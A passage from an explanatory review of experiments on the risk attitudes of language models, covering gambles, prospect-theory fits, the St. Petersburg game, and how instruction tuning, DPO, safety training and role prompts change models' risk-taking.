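| Qwen3 30B | reasoning | 726 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 7B | instruction-tuned | 215 | 121 | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3 7B | reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

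In every pair, the mathematical or reasoning version was more decisive and came closer to maximising expected value. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the clusters.

Olmo 3's developers published models from intermediate stages of training, so the stages can be compared. The reasoning version already fitted the theory almost perfectly after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Two later stages made little difference.

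The instruction-tuned version started from this same fine-tuned reasoning model. Further fine-tuning made it follow expected value less reliably, and its correlation with the fitted theory was only 0.80.

One possible explanation is that it no longer worked through the problem before answering. If so, mathematical training matters mainly because it makes a model do a calculation for each question. The difference between GPT-4o's immediate and step-by-step answers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation, since the model's training was the same in both cases. To separate the effect of training from that of reasoning before answering, an experimenter could make a reasoning model answer immediately and let its instruction-tuned counterpart reason first.

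The requests for an explanation don't provide this test. Ge and colleagues asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a conversational model would naturally write the letter first, and a calculation that follows can't change it. This may be why asking for mathematical explanations didn't make the conversational models better at following expected value. For most models, asking for one sentence raised the correlation with the expected-value maximiser, and asking for mathematics often lowered it again. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it.

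Mikaelson and colleagues compared direct answers with prompted reasoning in OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. The early models were closer to risk neutral when they reasoned first, and also when they saw all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time. Both conditions make it easier to calculate and compare expected values. They made less difference to later models, as one would expect if those models calculate whether or not the prompt encourages it.

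### Newer models

The newest OpenAI model in the experiment by Ge and colleagues is GPT-5.1. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested a slightly later group of nine tuned models on choices between sure amounts and 50:50 gambles, with gains and losses of up to £12. The table shows how often eight of them took the gamble.

| Model | When the gamble had the higher expected value | When it had the lower expected value |
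|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 | 94–100% | 0–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% | 23% |

The ninth model, GPT-4o mini, took the gamble 54% of the time even when it had the lower expected value.

Prospect theory still gave the best fit for eight of the nine models. According to Marks and Vollberg, it captures departures from expected value that a simpler theory misses. For example, most of the models took the sure option when both options had the same expected value. Some of the gambles mixed gains with losses, so these choices can properly measure lambda, the loss-aversion parameter. Its estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with the human median of 2.25 from 1992. Prospect theory can therefore fit best even when the models show little or no loss aversion.

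Models released since the middle of 2026 don't simply maximise expected value either. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral when Mikaelson and colleagues offered it a 50% chance of 20 tokens, but not when the stakes were larger. They gave six models a gamble with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, and raised that expected value from $10 to $10 million. The next table shows roughly how far below the expected value each certainty equivalent was.

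| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Claude Opus 5 would have accepted about $8.5 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The other two models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

The 1992 formulas can't describe this pattern with one set of parameters. Their power function, like the one fitted to the Sydney and Hong Kong lotteries, implies that a chooser who gives up 5% at $10 also gives up 5% at $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues note that people in experiments with real payoffs also became more cautious as the stakes rose. The newer models could have learned this caution from human text, or their later training could have made them more careful about decisions with large consequences.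 The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

### Described and experienced odds

Ge and colleagues included the histories because people treat odds differently when they learn them from experience. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, give the example of a choice between a 10% chance of losing 32 and a sure loss of 3. Most people take the sure loss when they read these odds, but most take the gamble when they have to discover the odds by clicking buttons that produce random payoffs.

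Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. People choose as if they give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they experience them. In studies where people sampled payoffs before deciding, the gap averaged 18.7 percentage points for choices between a risky and a safe option and 7 points for choices between two risky options.

Some of the gap can come from small samples. Someone who clicks ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 10%. But small samples can't explain all of it, because Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found a gap even when the risky option had two equally likely outcomes. When choosing from experience, people took more risk for gains than for losses, the reverse of the usual pattern.

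A language model that reads a history of payoffs doesn't go through this process, because it can't decide how long to sample and it sees every payoff at once. Kopsacheilis (2017), in *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences*, found a smaller gap among people who were given a table of the payoffs they had already sampled. A list of past payoffs is therefore probably closer to a description than to ordinary experience, which is why Ge and colleagues call their version the description–history gap.

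When shown past outcomes instead of stated odds, all seven frontier models made choices that were further from expected value and closer to people's. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and much larger for the conversational models. Most of the smaller open models also shifted a lot, including those trained for reasoning. People's choices moved towards expected value, which may explain why the reasoning models became more similar to them.

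The histories fit in the models' context, and many models followed expected value better with 100 payoffs than with 20. They may have miscounted the payoffs. To calculate an expected value from a list, a model has to count how often each payoff occurs, and a conversational model has to do this without writing anything down. Counting errors would make its choices less consistent without changing its attitude to risk. Giving the same model the totals, such as "16 of 20 payoffs were $5,000", would test this.

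When choosing from past outcomes, DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also differed from people in the direction of their distortion. Their gammas were between 0.72 and 0.82, so they overweighted rare events, which people underweight in this setting. These estimates are uncertain because the fitted theory's predictions correlated with the three models' choices at less than 0.6.

Histories probably make the reasoning models easier to describe. Random sampling turned the three pairs into many slightly different gambles, which should narrow down the possible parameters. The exponent and gamma were 1.01 and 0.99 for GPT-5.1 and 0.99 and 1.00 for DeepSeek-R1, as they should be for an expected-value maximiser.

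### Learning from repeated choices

In other experiments, the model chooses repeatedly and sees the result each time. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people chose between two unknown options for 100 rounds. After each round, they saw what both options had paid. In two of the tasks, one option always paid nothing and the other was a gamble with a rare large payoff. The table shows how often the models and people took the gamble. The models' results are ranges because the researchers supplied the earlier rounds either as a conversation or as a summary in every prompt.

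| Gamble | Expected value | People | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of gaining 1, 10% chance of losing 10 | −0.1 | 71% | 74–85% | 82–90% |
| 90% chance of losing 1, 10% chance of gaining 10 | 0.1 | 28% | 14–16% | 33–49% |

On average, people and models both behaved as if they underweighted the rare event, so the models look fairly human. But the models mostly seem to have picked whichever option had paid more in the last round. In 90% of rounds, the gamble that usually gains 1 pays more than the option of getting nothing, so anyone who follows this rule takes the gamble about 90% of the time. Across four tasks, the rule matched 67% of people's choices and between 78% and 91% of the models', depending on the model and how it received the earlier rounds.

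People and the models differed most clearly after a rare event. When the gamble lost 10, the models avoided it in the next round, but the loss had almost no effect on their choices the round after that. Surprises made people more likely to switch options, even in the wrong direction. Among people who had just chosen the safe option, 58% switched to the gamble after seeing it lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it gain 1. People's sensitivity to a rare event was lowest three rounds later and then rose again. The models showed neither pattern, so their average choices resembled people's but came from a different process.

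In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) found another way models fail to learn like people. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek chose between two planets that each had a 25% chance of yielding gold, and saw only the result for the planet they visited. People divided their visits about evenly. The models almost always began with the planet listed first, and in at least 90% of runs with the least random settings, they made 80% or more of their visits to a single planet. This repetition didn't reduce their expected gold, since the planets were equally good, but it shows how a small effect of listing order can grow into what looks like a strong preference.

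In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 360 people, 120 for each of three tasks, with GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In one task, the Iowa Gambling Task, the chooser draws cards from four decks for 80 rounds. Two decks offer large rewards but lose money over time because of their penalties, and the other two offer smaller rewards but do better over time. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did.

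In a fitted learning model, the five language models relied more on accumulated past outcomes than people did. This seems to contradict the short memory that Horowitz and Plonsky found. Differences between the models may explain this, since GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Horowitz and Plonsky tested, are smaller versions of two that Li and colleagues tested. The tasks also differed. For example, the Iowa task shows only the chosen deck's result, so a player can't copy the option that did best in the last round.

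The Cambridge Gambling Task shows the odds, so the chooser doesn't have to learn them. The chooser sees ten red and blue boxes, guesses which colour of box hides a coin, and bets between 5% and 95% of the current score. All five models almost always picked the more common colour. People bet cautiously when the split was 6 to 4 and much more when it was 9 to 1. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet around 90% of their score whatever the split.

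Li and colleagues count these high bets as close to optimal because betting 95% every time maximises the expected score. But that average depends on a few very lucky runs. A player who bets 95% twice, winning once and losing once, keeps less than a tenth of the original score. The score grows fastest in the long run with bets of 20% at odds of 6 to 4 and 80% at 9 to 1. People raised their bets as the odds improved, which was closer to this than the high bets were.

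## The St. Petersburg game and the reasons behind a cautious bid

A player who bets 95% of the score every time relies on a few very lucky runs for a high average. The St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, takes this to an extreme. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Half of all games pay $2, and three quarters pay no more than $4. Yet the expected value is infinite, because every possible outcome adds a dollar to it:

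½·2 + ¼·4 + ⅛·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

An expected-value maximiser would therefore pay any price for a single game, but people won't. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) puts the limit for most people at $20 for a game with the same prizes as here. Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, says people rarely pay more than $10 for a version with prizes half as large.

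A language model that bids $10 or $20 therefore gives an answer similar to a person's. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 28 models that play this game also reach their answers the way people do.

### Several routes to a low bid

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed in 1738 that the utility of money is its logarithm. If we ignore the player's prior wealth, the expected utility of the game is

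½·ln 2 + ¼·ln 4 + ⅛·ln 8 + … = ln 2 · (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 2 ln 2 = ln 4

That is the utility of $4, so the game is worth $4. If prior wealth is included, someone with $100 would pay at most about $7.80, and someone with $10,000 would pay at most about $14.20.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes other reasons to bid little. Gabriel Cramér suggested in 1728 that beyond some very large sum, extra money has no added value. If that sum is about $17 million, the maximum price is roughly $25. The Comte de Buffon argued in 1777 for ignoring any outcome with a probability below 1 in 10,000, which leaves 13 outcomes that each add a dollar to the expected value. A bidder might also go by the median payoff, which is between $2 and $4.

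These explanations are hard to tell apart from one bid, but they can predict different bids when the rules change. In one version that Huang and colleagues used, the game stops after 20 tosses, and a player who has seen no heads gets $2²⁰, or $1,048,576. Each of the 20 tosses on which the first heads could land adds $1 to the expected value, and the 1 in 2²⁰ chance of no heads adds another $1, so the capped game has an expected value of $21.

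| Reason for the bid | Full game | Game capped at 20 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | infinite | $21 |
| Logarithmic utility, ignoring prior wealth | $4 | $4 (lower by less than a thousandth of a cent) |
| No extra value above about $17 million | $25 | $21 |
| Ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000 | $13 | $13 |
| Median payoff | $2 to $4 | $2 to $4 |

A model might also repeat a figure from a discussion of the paradox in its training data. In that case, we could not use its bid for the full game to predict what it would bid under other rules.

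### Bids for the full game

Huang and colleagues explained the rules to each model and asked for the most it would pay to play. They took the median of each model's answers, ten at temperature 0 and thirty at temperature 0.7. Of the 28 models, 25 made finite bids at temperature 0, with a median of $20, and 26 did at temperature 0.7, with a median of $10.

Both medians match sample answers in the prompt, which asked for a specific number, "e.g., 10, 20, 100". The samples probably don't fully explain the bids. In another condition, the models had to state the expected value before bidding, and the answer format contained no sample numbers. The medians were again $10 and $20, and 23 models made finite bids at each temperature. Most models therefore didn't turn an infinite expected value into an infinite bid.

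### What happened when the game changed

Besides capping the game, the study made three other changes. In one, the model had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price per game. In another, it had either $100 or $10,000 and could play once. The last assigned it one of three occupations in Washington: sorter of agricultural products, registered nurse, or computer and information systems manager.

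Huang and colleagues sorted the responses into three classes. "Computationally rational" responses go to a mathematical limit, such as the exact expected value, the entire budget or infinity. "Human-like" responses move in the direction they expect of people but don't reach such a limit. They call the rest "conditionally rational". The table gives the number of models in each class at temperature 0.

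| Change | Human-like response | Human-like | Conditionally rational | Computationally rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-toss limit | lower bid than for the full game, but not $21 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| 100 plays | higher bid per game than for one game with $100, but below $100 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| $100 or $10,000 | higher but limited bid with more money | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Occupation | higher bid in a better-paid occupation | 4 | 24 | 0 |

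#### The capped game

Capping the prizes makes the game worse, so it should lower bids or leave them unchanged. Instead, 25 of the 28 models were classed as computationally rational, which here means that they bid $21 or, in some cases, an infinite or impossible amount.

At temperature 0.7, the class contained 26 models, but the median bid for the full game was $10. At least 11 models must therefore have bid $10 or less for the full game and then apparently offered more for the capped one. This is inconsistent with every row of the earlier table and with any stable preference for more money over less. It is the study's best evidence that the low bids didn't come from a consistent valuation of the game, and it doesn't depend on how people would bid.

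One possible explanation is that these models give the expected value when it is finite and a conventional figure when it is infinite. The request for a specific number would encourage this because it rules out infinity as an answer.

A risk-neutral player should pay up to $21, the game's expected value, so a bid of that amount is not in itself a mistake. Using the expected value where it can be calculated may be sensible if the stakes are small compared with the player's wealth. A $21 bid is still risky, because the player gets back less than $21 in 15 out of 16 games.

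The labels can also mislead. A model that stopped valuing money above $17 million would lower its bid from $25 to $21, and the $21 bid would class it as computationally rational. A player with logarithmic utility who rounds to whole dollars would bid $4 both times and miss the human-like class. Many real people would miss it too, because in an experiment that Huang and colleagues cite, people made much the same low bids whether or not the game was capped.

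#### Repetition, wealth and occupation

In the repeated game, a player with $10,000 can afford at most $100 per game for 100 games, and 15 models bid that much. To get the money back, the player realistically needs at least one prize of $8,192 or more, and the chance of that is about 2.4%.

The human-like class is less informative here because the comparison changes the amount of money as well as the number of games. The model has $10,000 in the repeated game but $100 in the single game used as a reference. A model that bids more only because it has more money would therefore seem to be responding to repetition. Comparing the repeated game with a single game at $10,000 would avoid this.

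When the models were told how much money they had and that they could play one game, 13 of them bid all of it at one or both levels of wealth, or gave an infinite bid. Someone who pays $100 gets back $64 or less in 63 out of 64 games. An expected-value maximiser would still bid all its money, but people would presumably be much more careful.

The result for occupations is weaker. The prompt named only the job, and the bids of 24 models did not rise steadily with the job's average pay. But it's not clear how much they should rise. If we treat the average annual wages as wealth, Bernoulli's formula gives maximum bids of about $16, $18 and $19. A person who answers in round numbers could easily bid $20 for all three jobs.

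### "Imagine you are a human"

Adding these words to the question made some responses more human-like. Across the four changes, human-like patterns at temperature 0 rose from 13 to 27 out of 112, and computationally rational ones fell from 53 to 40. But 73 patterns stayed in the same non-human class. Bids fell in 32 of 140 comparisons and rose in 22. For the full game, seven models raised their bids and four lowered them.

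In the capped game, only two models lowered their bids when told to imagine being human. When the models also had to state the expected value first, 16 of the 28 lowered their bids. Stating the expected value without the instruction to imagine being human left 25 models in the computationally rational class, so the larger effect required both.

Perhaps the models treat the plain question as a request for a calculation. Once the calculation has its own line in the answer, they can give a different number for what a person would pay. If so, many of them have some idea that people bid less than $21 but don't use it in their own bids, which would be another case of a model's choices differing from what it knows about people.

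### Before and after instruction tuning

Huang and colleagues also compared three pairs of models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, describing each pair as a base model and its instruction-tuned version. At temperature 0, the tuned model bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons and more in 5. The response patterns changed less often. According to the main text, 30 of 42 stayed the same and 10 became more human-like, though the appendix gives 28 and 12.

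The total of 42 gives the occupation test a lot of weight because it counts each of the three occupations separately. All 18 occupation entries stayed the same. Among the other 24, the appendix shows 12 improvements and 10 unchanged patterns, so tuning looks more effective without the occupations. At temperature 0.7, only 8 of the 24 improved and 13 stayed the same. "Improved" also includes a move from computationally to conditionally rational, which does not necessarily make a model more like people.

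In one of the three pairs of base and tuned models, both models have apparently been tuned. The supposed base model is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which its developer, Qwen, describes as already post-trained. The pretrained-only version is a separate release, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which isn't among the 28 models.

Even the two real base models learned partly from model-generated text, because Qwen used earlier models to write mathematical textbooks and question-and-answer pairs for the pretraining data. A base model's tendency to bid the expected value could therefore come from this material, so the comparison can't show what a model learns from human text alone.

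The choice of models also limits how far the result generalizes. Huang and colleagues excluded 18 models, in nine base-and-tuned pairs, because they couldn't calculate the expected value of the St. Petersburg game. This ensured that the remaining models understood the mathematics, but it probably also raised the share that bid $21. Two of the excluded models, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 27B, might have bid quite differently in the capped game.

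### From a pattern of bids to a process

Huang and colleagues defined the human-like responses from earlier research and did not give their prompts to people, though they acknowledge that a matched experiment would be stronger. Their counts therefore show how many models fit a particular idea of human behaviour, but not how many people would. The capped game suggests that the number of people could be low.

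Most of the models also answered with reasoning switched off; the exceptions included o3 and Grok 4. A model that could reason first might consider how likely it was to lose money and bid less than $21. It might also follow the expected value more closely, as models with more mathematical training tend to do in simpler gambles. Asking for the expected value first only partly substitutes for reasoning, because it directs the model to one calculation. When asked for it, 22 models bid up to the limit in the repeated game, up from 15.

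A better test of process starts with a theory that predicts more than the choice. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tried this with purchases instead of gambles. Twelve models chose between a standard and a premium product, such as two jars of jam, after reading that the purchase was, for example, a treat or a routine replacement. Wording that suggested pleasure made the average model more than twice as likely to choose the premium product, and it shifts people's choices in the same direction.

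According to the theory they tested, this shift occurs because thinking of a purchase as a pleasure draws people's attention towards quality and away from price. Sun and colleagues varied price and quality separately in ten of the models to check for both changes. Only 26% of the combinations of model and wording showed both, so the models mostly reached a human-like choice without the change in attention that is supposed to cause it. This is evidence against a shared process only if the theory is right about people, which the experiment did not test.

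Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave the same 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and to agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's on 13 tasks. On those tasks, a classifier given only the scores reached 0.55 at telling people from agents, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given data on how the people and agents played, such as whether they repeated a choice after winning, reached 0.88.

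Differences like these are good evidence that two decision-makers work differently, but a match would be weaker evidence that they work alike. Rmus and colleagues trained models directly on the human patterns in three tasks. The average gap between the models' patterns and people's was 0.22 standard deviations after this training, compared with 0.40 after training only on people's individual actions. On tasks the models hadn't been trained for, the gaps were 0.66 and 0.62 respectively, so the advantage disappeared. Similarly, a model could learn to lower its St. Petersburg bid when the prizes are capped and raise it when it has more money, without weighing risks as a person does.

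## How each stage of training changes risk attitudes

Most models have some attitude to risk before a researcher trains them to choose in a particular way. If that attitude comes from human text, base models should show it most clearly, because they have learned only to predict text. The evidence so far doesn't show that they do, partly because base models are hard to test.

### Base and tuned models compared

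Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared six small models. They first gave each a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, in which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks and 23 to 28 counts as average. They asked the questions without assigning the model a role, then told it to play a cautious investor or an aggressive one. The last column is from a separate test with lotteries.

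| Model | Type | Score, no role | Score, cautious role | Score, aggressive role | Lottery choices predicted by best formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | mathematical | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 74% |
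| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | reasoning | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 60% |

When given no role to play, both instruction-tuned models scored a little lower than their base versions, so tuning may have made them slightly more cautious. The base models' average scores are weak evidence of any risk attitude, because a model that answered at random would also score near the middle of the scale.

For the lottery test, Wang, Li and Chen generated thousands of pairs of gambles and recorded which one each model chose. They fitted several utility functions to the choices and checked how many new choices each predicted correctly. They conclude that instruction-tuned models behave consistently with standard utility functions, while base and "RLHF-aligned" models fit less well. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. But the "RLHF-aligned"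 models seem to be the mathematical and reasoning ones, and the appendix describes Qwen2.5 7B Instruct as trained to match human preferences. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of human ratings.

#### What the fits show

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, six of the seven formulas in the detailed results predicted only 55 to 56% of choices, barely better than a coin flip. The exception, at 94%, was Epstein–Zin utility, which economists use to study saving over time. With the fitted parameters, it almost reduces to

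(p₁·x₁^(1−r) + p₂·x₂^(1−r))^(1/(1−r))

where r is about 3.5. This is the certainty equivalent for the utility function that Song and colleagues fitted to the transport surveys. That function was also among the six that failed, although with the same r it ranks every pair of gambles in the same order.

The difference must therefore come from the fitting. At an r of 3.5, the utilities of amounts of $100 or more differ by less than 0.00001, so the logistic choice rule gives each option a probability close to 50% unless decisiveness is very large. Using certainty equivalents avoids this problem because they are in dollars.

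The successful fit describes a very cautious model. One sample question offers a choice between a gamble with an even chance of $100 or $200 and one with a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. The first gamble is worth $150 on average and the second $128. With an r of 3.5, their certainty equivalents are about $123 and $127, so the model would take the second.

The fit for base Llama contains almost no information about its attitude to risk. The fitting method starts with a rough guess for each parameter and revises it to match the model's choices. For r, the guess averaged about 0.8 and the final estimate was 0.91, with an interval from almost 0 to 1.94. The estimates for the other parameters also stayed close to the starting guesses.

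The Qwen comparison may contain a mistake. In the September 2025 version of the paper, six of the seven formulas have the same accuracy, to two decimal places, for the base and tuned models. Two models that answered thousands of questions differently would be very unlikely to produce this result.

#### Could the base models still have human attitudes?

Human risk attitudes could be present in the base models without appearing in this experiment. People's most distinctive choices involve losses and small probabilities. The lotteries contained no losses, and the chance of the larger prize was always between 20% and 80%, so the experiment left out three of the four cases in the fourfold pattern.

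A base model may answer a question as any of the writers in its training text would, and some of those writers are cautious while others are reckless. Its choices would then look inconsistent even if each writer's attitude to risk were stable. They would also look inconsistent if the model had a habit of picking whichever option is labeled "A".

Wang, Li and Chen limited all answers to 50 tokens and gave the reasoning model examples of one-letter answers, so it had little chance to reason. This may be why it fitted poorly here, even though reasoning models usually follow expected value closely.

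### Which changes carry over

Wang, Li and Chen also tried to give the models new risk attitudes. They created six artificial choosers, ranging from strongly risk seeking to risk averse, and used the choosers' decisions as examples. Putting up to 40 examples in the prompt didn't help the models match new choices.

Training on the examples worked much better. With supervised fine-tuning, the models matched 58% to 97% of new choices. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, they matched 85% to 98%. When choosing among four lotteries instead of two, the DPO models matched 71% to 94% of choices, compared with 25% for guessing.

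The new attitudes carried over only weakly to other kinds of questions. The most risk-seeking artificial chooser would value an even chance of $100 or $200 at about $179. After DPO on that chooser's choices, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched 98% of them, but the model's score on the financial questionnaire rose only from 25.6 to 28.9. Telling the original model to play an aggressive investor raised the score to 42.2. Similar training changed a Qwen model's answers about financial risks more than its answers about health, ethics or social life.

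Training was more effective than assigning a role at producing particular choices between lotteries, but assigning a role changed the questionnaire answers more. The experiment doesn't show whether either trained attitude would last through further training on something else.

#### Training on statements about risk

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tried the reverse, training models on statements about risk and then testing their choices. They first gave two instruction-tuned models 400 personas, such as a software engineer interested in day trading, and estimated prospect theory parameters from the models' choices. The table compares the average estimates with the 1992 human medians.

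| Chooser | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | Lambda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| People, 1992 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.25 |

OLMo's estimates are almost exactly those of an expected-value maximiser. The prompt may have encouraged this by stating the expected value of each gamble. Liu, Yang and Tam conclude that both OLMo and Llama are strongly inclined to take risks, but that is a possible reading only for Llama.

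The next stage used DPO to favour statements that suited each persona. For a risk-seeking persona, for example, the preferred statement might call risky bets thrilling, while the rejected one might favour safer options. When Llama later played new characters who avoid risk for both gains and losses, its lambda rose from 0.32 before training to 0.55. For risk-seeking characters, it fell from 0.42 to 0.16. The exponent for gains changed by less than 0.01 in every case.

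The training therefore made Llama distinguish more between characters, but even for the cautious ones, lambda remained far from the human value. In the abstract of the published version, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) claim an improvement only in the loss parameters.

Even that improvement is doubtful, because Liu, Yang and Tam treat a higher exponent for losses as a sign of more risk-taking, while their formula implies the opposite. With an exponent of 1.12 and unweighted probabilities, an even chance of losing $100 has a value of −87λ and a sure loss of $50 a value of −80λ, so the chooser takes the sure loss. Training raised Llama's exponent for losses from 1.14 to 1.24 for the risk-seeking characters. They count this as a success, but the higher exponent alone would make the model more cautious about losses.

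### Does safety training cause caution?

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, argue that teaching a model to be harmless, helpful and honest also makes it avoid risk. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that had received little such training. They used about 60 example conversations for each quality, keeping a quarter for testing, and fine-tuned each copy of the model on the remaining examples for one quality or for all three. Each copy then decided how much of $10 to stake on a coin flip that would double the stake or lose it.

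The original model staked $6.98 on average. The copy trained to be harmless staked $5 every time, and the one trained to be helpful staked $4.98 on average. The copy trained on all three qualities staked $1.82 and described itself as risk averse in 98% of its answers. It also staked the least of all the models when they were prompted to be risk-loving.

The coin flip has the same expected value whatever the stake, so a risk-neutral chooser has no reason to prefer one amount to another. The harmless copy always staked $5, but half the money could just be a conventional answer. The copy that staked $1.82 provides better evidence of caution, but it was trained on three times as many examples as the others. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng attribute its extra caution to the combination of qualities, though the amount of training could also explain it.

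A comparison between shares and government bonds gave similar results. With average returns from outside recessions, the original model put 54% of its money into shares and the copy trained on all three qualities put in 35%. With returns from recessions, they put in 43% and 4%. American shares lost money on average in the recessions since 2000, so someone who cared only about expected value would have bought none, which makes the recession result less worrying.

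#### How far other evidence agrees

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) tested 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker*, the expanded version of the study, and found that those with higher safety ratings tended to be more risk averse. They also fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o. They estimate that a 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduces its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%.

All five models were already conversational or instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows how extra training affects a tuned model but not how a base model becomes cautious.

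Other researchers' results support part of the argument. In the experiment by Wang, Li and Chen, tuned models scored slightly lower on the risk questionnaire than their base versions, and tuned Qwen3 models mostly bid less in the St. Petersburg game. But these comparisons cover instruction tuning in general, and safety training is only part of that.

Their results also conflict with the idea that tuning makes caution hard to override, because instruction-tuned models responded more strongly to an aggressive role than base models did. The persistent caution that Ouyang, Yun and Zheng found may therefore be specific to repeated training on a small set of examples.

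GPT-4o is further evidence that safety training doesn't always make models cautious, though it may do so for some. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng describe GPT-4o as extensively trained for safety, yet Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, found that it was risk neutral when it valued gambles. In the published version, they report the same for most of the models they tested.

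### Does a role reveal an attitude or replace it?

Hartley and colleagues used GPT-4o to study how personality affects risk-taking. They wrote prompts that raised or lowered each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness to experience and conscientiousness. They then asked GPT-4o for its certainty equivalent for each of a series of gambles and fitted prospect theory to the answers.

Prompting GPT-4o with different personalities made it risk averse or risk seeking. Openness had the largest effect, as it does in some studies of people, and the resulting pattern resembled the human one. The older GPT-4 Turbo was less consistent. Its risk-taking changed steadily as the prompt described a trait more strongly, but not as the prompt moved from one description of the trait to its opposite.

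One role makes the risk-neutral GPT-4o cautious and another makes it reckless, so the two roles can't both reveal its own attitude. More likely, GPT-4o has learned how open or anxious people tend to behave and uses this to play each role. This supports the claim that models can predict people's choices, although Hartley and colleagues didn't compare GPT-4o with specific individuals.

In the table from Wang, Li and Chen, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct has the lowest score of the six models with no role, making it the most cautious, and the highest when playing an aggressive investor. If some of its original caution had remained, it should have been relatively cautious in that role too. On that questionnaire, the role seems to have replaced the model's original attitude. The fine-tuned Mistral model, however, stayed cautious when told to love risk.

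An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer as a helpful assistant, which is something like a role, so its answers without an assigned role aren't necessarily more authentic. For a practical decision, the relevant risk attitude is the one the model shows under the instructions it will receive.

### Choices and self-description

Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that models they trained on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking. This suggests that the training affected something that choices and self-descriptions share.

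The experiment by Wang, Li and Chen points to a similar link. Each training example contained only a pair of lotteries and the letter of the chosen one, but models trained on risk-seeking choices also gave somewhat bolder answers on the questionnaire. Liu, Yang and Tam found that statements about risk also had some influence on choices.

One explanation is that a trained model can detect its own tendency to gamble and report it. Another is that training makes the model answer more like a bold person. In human text, people who gamble tend to describe themselves as daring. A model that took on this character would therefore change both its choices and its self-description without observing its own behaviour.

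To separate these explanations, an experimenter could ask the trained model to predict its own answers to new and unusual gambles, then give an untrained copy the training examples and ask it to predict the same answers. If the trained model did no better than the copy, there would be no need to suppose that it had special access to its own choices.

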